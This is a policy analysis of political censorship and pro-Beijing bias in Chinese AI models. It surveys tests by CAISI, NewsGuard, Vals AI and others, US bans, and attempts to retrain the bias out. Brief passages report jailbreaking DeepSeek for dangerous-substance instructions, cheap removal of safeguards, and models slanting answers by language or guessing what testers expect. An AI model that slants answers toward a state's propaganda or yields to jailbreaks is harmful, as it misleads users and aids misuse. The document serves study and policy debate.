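Secretary Lutnick presented the September evaluation as a victory. In NIST's announcement he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful. In disclaimers quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, it called the results preliminary, acknowledged that the measurements had known methodological limitations, and said the report did not assert that any model was superior.

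One of the angriest responses came from Eric Hartford, who makes open models with their refusals removed. Hartford's essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the evaluation a political hit piece that protects American companies from a free competitor. Hartford accepts the result on narratives, but argues that it is neither surprising nor a security vulnerability for a model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese censorship law to reflect Chinese perspectives. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the result means, and Hartford has a point, since CAISI counted talking points and did not test whether they persuade anyone or harm a business that uses the model. NIST's statement that censorship "may pose a risk" to national security is a judgement that goes beyond what CAISI measured.

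Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models and never tested US models for American bias. The first complaint is only partly right, because CAISI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model, but not Meta's Llama or France's Mistral. The second is stronger, because CAISI tested the US models on Chinese narratives but tested no model on US government narratives. Such a test would not change DeepSeek's score, but it would matter a great deal to a government choosing between Chinese and US suppliers, such as Brazil's or Indonesia's. For those governments, Lutnick's warning about foreign AI applies to American models too.

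CAISI's later work counts against the suspicion that it publishes only what suits Washington. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, and that Kimi was relatively uncensored in English. These findings don't verify the September test, but they make it less likely that CAISI deliberately distorted the results.

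The private question set is a more serious problem. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which claims CAISI marked as inaccurate. A false statement about what happened in Tiananmen Square is a factual error, while "Taiwan is part of China" is a position in a dispute over sovereignty. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, treated the Taiwan statement as a false claim in its own audit of Chinese chatbots. If CAISI flagged many such statements, its score partly measures disagreement with US policy.

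### What other testers found

The best check on a secret test is whether people with different questions and interests get similar results, and here they agree on the direction of the finding. China Media Project (2025) reported in June 2025, three months before CAISI, that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released. The report used data from SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit that puts politically sensitive questions to models. CAISI used its own questions and ranked the same model as the most censored it had tested.

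The size of the effect is a separate question. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that five leading Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60 percent of the time when tested on false narratives promoted by Beijing. In Aleph Alpha's test, 59 to 83 percent of the Chinese models' answers were less than balanced.

These figures can't be compared directly with CAISI's 5 and 12 percent because they measure different things. Aleph Alpha judged each answer as a whole and counted refusals and changes of subject against the model. CAISI measured the share of listed talking points that each answer repeated. An answer that repeated one talking point out of eight and evaded the rest of the question would score 12.5 percent on CAISI's measure, while Aleph Alpha would presumably mark the whole answer as unbalanced. NewsGuard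 started from false claims that were already circulating, which is a harder test for a chatbot than an open question about history. Each of the three figures is meaningful only with its definition, and none is the true rate of censorship.

CAISI's choice of subjects may also have hidden some of the effect, because a test limited to questions about China would miss Party messaging in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an experiment by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), tested Chinese models on questions about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. It reports that Kimi switched to Party messaging in about one in three answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country in question. Qwen's claim that Kosovo belongs to China is the same kind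 of error.

### The newest measurements

The broadest recent comparison comes from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. In October 2026 Ozerov published the results of asking Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in five languages. Each answer received a score between −1 and +1 for its "pro-China lean". An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority, or describes the Chinese government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive. This measure is broader than CAISI's because an answer can lean towards China without containing anything false. Vals AI also states openly whose viewpoint it uses.

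Chinese models are mostly at the pro-China end of the list, with DeepSeek's R1 first. But Solar Pro 4, a South Korean model, ranks as more pro-China than several Chinese models, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks as less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A buyer can therefore infer something about a model's politics from its being Chinese, but would learn more by testing the model.

Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions. The other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse the official position, which is the behaviour China's national standard rewards. Vals AI lets readers choose whether a refusal scores zero, scores as fully pro-China or is left out of the average, so they can see how that choice can change a model's ranking.

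The same model can also answer differently in different settings. Telling a model it was working inside a US company generally reduced its lean, and some models gave more favourable answers when told the company was in mainland China than when told it was in the US. Chinese models usually leaned less when they ran in software for coding agents than as plain chatbots. Forcing them to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models then reasoned more often about what answer the tester expected. CAISI's rates come from one way of asking, so a business that uses DeepSeek with its own instructions and software could see a higher or lower rate.

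### Are American models a neutral baseline?

American models are the baseline for CAISI's ratio, but they also repeat some of Beijing's narratives. NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots, ten from Western companies and one from DeepSeek, on ten false pro-China claims. Together they repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and more often in Mandarin. Even if DeepSeek had repeated every claim in English, the other ten would have averaged about 16 percent, several times the 2 to 3 percent that CAISI found for US models using its own questions.

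NewsGuard attributes the difference between the languages to chatbots' sources, since state-sponsored content heavily influences Mandarin-language websites. Ozerov's results fit this explanation. Most of the models, including American ones, leaned further towards China in Simplified Chinese than in English. Ozerov connects this with earlier research showing that models tend to be more favourable to a country with little press freedom when asked in that country's language. A government that controls its media can thus shape foreign models without regulating them, because its newspapers and websites supply so much of the text in its language.

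Some of what CAISI measured in Chinese therefore has nothing to do with DeepSeek's obligations under Chinese law, and a model's lean in Chinese does not by itself show that someone aligned it on purpose. The US models also scored so low that a small change in their scores would change the ratio a lot. If they had scored 6 percent in Chinese instead of 2 to 3, the same 12 percent from V3.1 would have been twice their score instead of four to six times it.

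American models also learn from Chinese state media, but on CAISI's questions they agreed with far fewer talking points than V3.1 did in Chinese. Ozerov likewise found that switching language changed Chinese models' answers much more than American models' answers. Shared source material should affect both groups, so the remaining difference has to come from how the Chinese developers select their training text or from their post-training. If American models' answers already slightly favour Beijing, comparing DeepSeek with them understates how far DeepSeek's answers are from neutral.

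## How have Western governments, companies and researchers responded?

Western governments have restricted DeepSeek mainly because of where it sends users' data, and seldom because of its political answers. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices a few days later, and the Czech Republic banned it from public administration in July. Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it transferred Germans' data to China. Officials in all four countries cited privacy or security.

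In Washington, censorship has been one of several complaints about Chinese chatbots. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". It found that the app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a US-designated Chinese military company, and that the model covertly manipulated its results to fit Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. It also found that DeepSeek had very probably copied American models and seemed to use restricted Nvidia chips. The committee recommended tighter export controls, action on the risks of Chinese models, and preparation for strategic surprise, but no measures specifically on chatbots' political answers.

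### What US law restricts

US law now restricts the use of DeepSeek in defence and intelligence work. Congress has passed most of its AI legislation since ChatGPT's release as part of the annual defence law, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The version enacted in December 2025 has two provisions on DeepSeek. One restricts AI from DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The other bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). The law firm Freshfields notes that the restrictions also cover contractors' work for defence and intelligence agencies, and compares them to the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment.

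The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the ban to civilian agencies in a late July 2026 order that it made public on 19 October. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party products developed using DeepSeek, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The department's concerns included the location of DeepSeek's servers and the possibility that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the order does not cover private computers or personal use. A bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would create a public list of AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and ban those systems from executive agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that this bill, too, was a response to US users' data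 being stored in China.

The DHS order covers both the DeepSeek app and products that American companies build on DeepSeek's weights and run on their own servers. Data protection is a good reason to ban the app, since whatever an official types into it goes to China, but a poor reason to ban the other products. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a different reason. It accepts that running a model locally keeps the data at home, but argues that the local copy still carries the Party's ideology and is easier for attackers to hijack. Code that the model writes for a start-up could also end up with a defence contractor.

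Governments may avoid citing ideology as a reason for restrictions because it is harder to defend in court. When the US Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it relied on the need to protect users' data, not on the fear that China would manipulate what Americans saw. A ban on private use of a chatbot because of the political content of its answers would face much stricter scrutiny under the First Amendment.

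Some lawmakers do object to censorship. In April 2026, two House committee chairmen criticized Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for using models "trained by China's censorship regime" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Seven months later, the joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee emphasized other issues in its five main findings: how widely American companies use Chinese models, why they choose them, copying from American models, dependence on China, and growing security risks.

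The chairmen mainly compare Chinese AI models to Huawei equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models are harder to remove because companies can adapt and rename them. Their first recommendation is to build an American alternative, and their second is to find out which models companies are running. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the inquiry also examined whether companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Restrictions on private use would not by themselves give those companies a cheap alternative.

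### Testing and disclosure

Remler's main proposal is faster public testing. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. Remler wants CAISI to publish one within 72 hours of every major release from seven Chinese developers, with tests for hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship, and asks Congress for $10–20 million a year to pay for it. Remler argues that even a preliminary result is better than letting companies adopt a model with no independent assessment. Remler also wants cloud companies to publish their own tests before they host Chinese models. Microsoft was the only large provider that had claimed to test one rigorously, and a related DeepSeek model on its service still censored answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen.

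CAISI's Chinese-language score rose from 9.3 percent for R1 to 25.7 percent for R1-0528, then fell to 12 percent for the later V3.1. Remler cites the rise as evidence that Chinese models become more aligned with Party ideology "with each newer, better model", but the V3.1 score does not fit that pattern.

A model's answers can also depend on how it is accessed, which a test of the weights alone would miss. *Guided Intelligence*, a 2026 China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested Kimi K2 Thinking without internet access and on Moonshot's international website. Without internet access, the model gave the official line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. On the website, where it could search the web, it gave balanced answers on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom, with sources such as Human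 Rights Watch, but broke off other answers and displayed a refusal.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of information guidance. Even one guided answer was enough for a model to fail this standard, and the researchers did not estimate how often such answers occur. They distinguish "hard propaganda", which repeats official slogans, from "soft propaganda", which steers users through emphasis and omission and is harder to identify reliably. For example, they count Kimi's repeated recommendation of a university study tour to Xinjiang as steering, though they could not establish a definite connection between the university and the Xinjiang government.

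Colville and colleagues argue that companies should have to disclose any third-party model they build on. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but not which AI. If a developer outside the EU builds a model on DeepSeek and publishes it under a new name, and a European company then puts it into a chatbot, the chatbot's users may never learn where the model came from. They also argue that the law gives the European company a reason to leave the model unchanged, because a company that substantially retrains or rebrands a model takes on the heavier duties of a "provider".

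Such a rule would cost little and would help a buyer decide what to test. It would not show how the chatbot answers, though, since Vals AI found a South Korean model whose answers leaned further towards China than those of several Chinese models.

### Retraining the models

Companies can also try to keep a cheap Chinese model but remove its political alignment. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. R1 1776 is a derivative model. The term also covers models trained on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. The evidence on whether censorship survives differs between retraining and distillation.

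CTGT, a San Francisco company, tried distillation by training a smaller "student" model on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), an exclusive for the news site Semafor. CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from four American labs judged the answers. A DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed, while the student answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that the research "calls into question whether it makes sense to ban these models".

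CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over, though possibly it was because CTGT designed the student model for financial calculations. If the training text was mostly about option prices and cash flows, it contained few of DeepSeek's political answers, and the student probably kept the politics of the model CTGT started from. A student trained on general conversation might inherit more of DeepSeek's censorship.

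Retraining starts from the Chinese model's weights, so the political post-training remains unless the new training overwrites it. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, tested four Japanese models built on Qwen. They asked 300 questions on subversion, national security and separatism from a test set published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University, and counted answers containing stock phrases of refusal or reservation. On average, seventeen Chinese models used such phrases in 40.7 percent of answers, the Japanese models in 11.7 percent and four of Meta's Llama models in 5.8 percent. Two of the Japanese models never used them, while the other two did so in 11 and 35.7 percent of answers. All four had received further training on Japanese text, so that training alone can't explain the difference between them.

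Counting phrases is a crude method. Some of the questions ask for help with spreading false information, and one Llama model refused 21.3 percent of the time, presumably out of ordinary caution. Counting can also miss official framing. One Japanese model answered that "Taiwan is an inseparable part of China", which contains none of the listed phrases. Ito and Takaguchi therefore also read individual answers, and confirmed that two of the models had lost much of their political slant. They asked all the questions in Chinese, so their rates may not match what Japanese users see.

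Colville and colleagues asked questions in Japanese of a Qwen-based model from Abeja, a company with grants from Japan's economy ministry. The model listed allegations of abuses in Xinjiang alongside Chinese government denials, and in one answer it added that it was inclined to support the official Chinese position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek V3, gave balanced information in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the researchers typed "it's" instead of "its", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

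CTGT's result and the Japanese findings are compatible because the two methods differ in what the new model inherits. A company that retrains a model will find it hard to know when it has finished. Colville and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek with the refusals removed still gave guided answers, which a developer who tests only questions about Tiananmen would not notice.

### Does censorship cost China users abroad?

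In ChinaFile, Wenhao Ma recalls that observers in 2023 expected censorship to hold Chinese chatbots back, and argues that DeepSeek and others have since competed successfully abroad. Adoption figures support this. Ito and Takaguchi counted about 440 million downloads of Alibaba's models by August 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. CBS News put the total for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, above three billion in October 2026, though it may have counted differently. Chinese open models had 17.1 percent of global downloads in 2025 and American ones 15.7 percent, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics*. On OpenRouter, a service that gives start-ups access to many models, the three most used in early 2026 were Chinese, and Remler reports that they cost as little as a seventeenth as much as American models.

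The opposing argument is that censorship reduces trust in Chinese AI. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, told Semafor that companies in regulated industries are "stuck in paralysis" over Chinese models, partly because they fear that inherited censorship could skew results. A bank, for example, might wonder how such a model would describe risk in the Chinese property market. Gorlla sells these companies alternatives, so he stands to benefit from their doubts. Cursor also faced criticism in March 2026 for building a coding model on Kimi. However, in a 2025 survey of 292 European AI users that Colville and colleagues cite, 87 percent were willing to use Chinese models.

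Both arguments can be right about different customers. A start-up that wants cheap code may never ask its model about Taiwan, while a bank or ministry has to justify its choice of model to others. Downloads are also a poor measure of trust, since one company's automated systems can download the same model many times. None of these figures separate distrust of political answers from worry about data, so they can't show how many customers Chinese developers have lost because of censorship alone.

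### The charge of double standards

Beijing rejects the American restrictions as political. Asked about the DHS ban in October 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "overstretching of the concept of national security" and the politicising of science, technology and trade, ABC News reported. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries. In response, Colville and colleagues argue that the Party decides what counts as manipulation. Beijing also claims broader powers at home than those it objects to. The DHS order covers government systems, while the Interim Measures allow the CAC to have foreign chatbots blocked for the whole public.

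The closest American parallel to China's content rules is President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality".

| | China's Interim Measures | The US order |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI services for the mainland public | Language models that federal agencies buy |
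| Political demand | Uphold core socialist values; avoid listed content | Be truthful; don't deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them |
| Compulsion | A legal duty, with filing before launch for most public chatbots | A condition of sale, which a company can decline |
| Penalties | Warnings, suspension, possible criminal liability | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |
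| Courts | No procedure in the Measures for contesting the CAC's interpretation; courts under Party leadership | Contract and free-speech claims before independent courts |

Like the Chinese rules, the American order lets a government decide which political answers are acceptable. It is not neutral between ideologies, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI and lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias among its concerns. It could also affect private users, because a company that trains one model for all its customers, as Chinese developers seem to do, may change that model to keep its federal contracts.

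But the differences in the table are large. An American company can refuse the government's terms and still sell to everyone else, and the order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace. A Chinese company that refuses the CAC's terms loses its public market at home. The charge of double standards has some merit against American claims to neutrality, but it doesn't make the two systems equivalent.

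### Is this an AI safety problem?

Colville and colleagues and Remler both accuse AI safety researchers of neglecting political control. Colville and colleagues say institutions such as the Centre for the Governance of AI have prioritised dialogue with China about superintelligence and sidelined political risks. Remler is harsher, calling the case for cooperating with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. However, the neglect isn't total, since Remler's report received funding from Coefficient Giving, one of the institutions Colville and colleagues criticise.

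They argue that China has shown how a state can control what models tell people, and that other states can use the same method. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that wider adoption can replicate the built-in controls at scale and entrench "Beijing-favored narratives and reasoning patterns". Evidence from other countries offers some support. Colville and colleagues found that a Qwen-based model from a university in the United Arab Emirates gave the facts in English about Emirati abuses in prisons in Yemen, but in Arabic called the same information unreliable. They also report that Indian models built on DeepSeek refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

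Political rules may also crowd out other safety work. Colville and colleagues cite sample test questions that they attribute to China's standards committee. The only one on biological weapons asks how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them. They also used a trick that is at least three years old to get DeepSeek's chatbot to give instructions for making dangerous substances.

That last finding also supports the other side, because a model that helps a poisoner is more dangerous than one that repeats a slogan about Taiwan. Hartford, for example, sees no security vulnerability in a Chinese model's politics. Albergotti concludes from CTGT's work that the spread of Chinese models is a smaller security risk than some believe. He worries more that people can remove safeguards against hacking as easily as they can remove censorship. The House committees do object to Chinese influence,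 but they also provide evidence for Albergotti's worry. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, and say that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

Neither Hartford nor Albergotti argues that studying censorship takes effort away from these dangers. That view is easier to infer from institutions' priorities. For example, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for misuse but not censorship.

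The two problems may overlap. Remler cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. If political training causes such failures, it is a safety problem even for people who never ask a chatbot about politics. The evidence for this is thin so far, because CrowdStrike's figure is a maximum for one model from early 2025 and the test does not show that political training caused the flaws.
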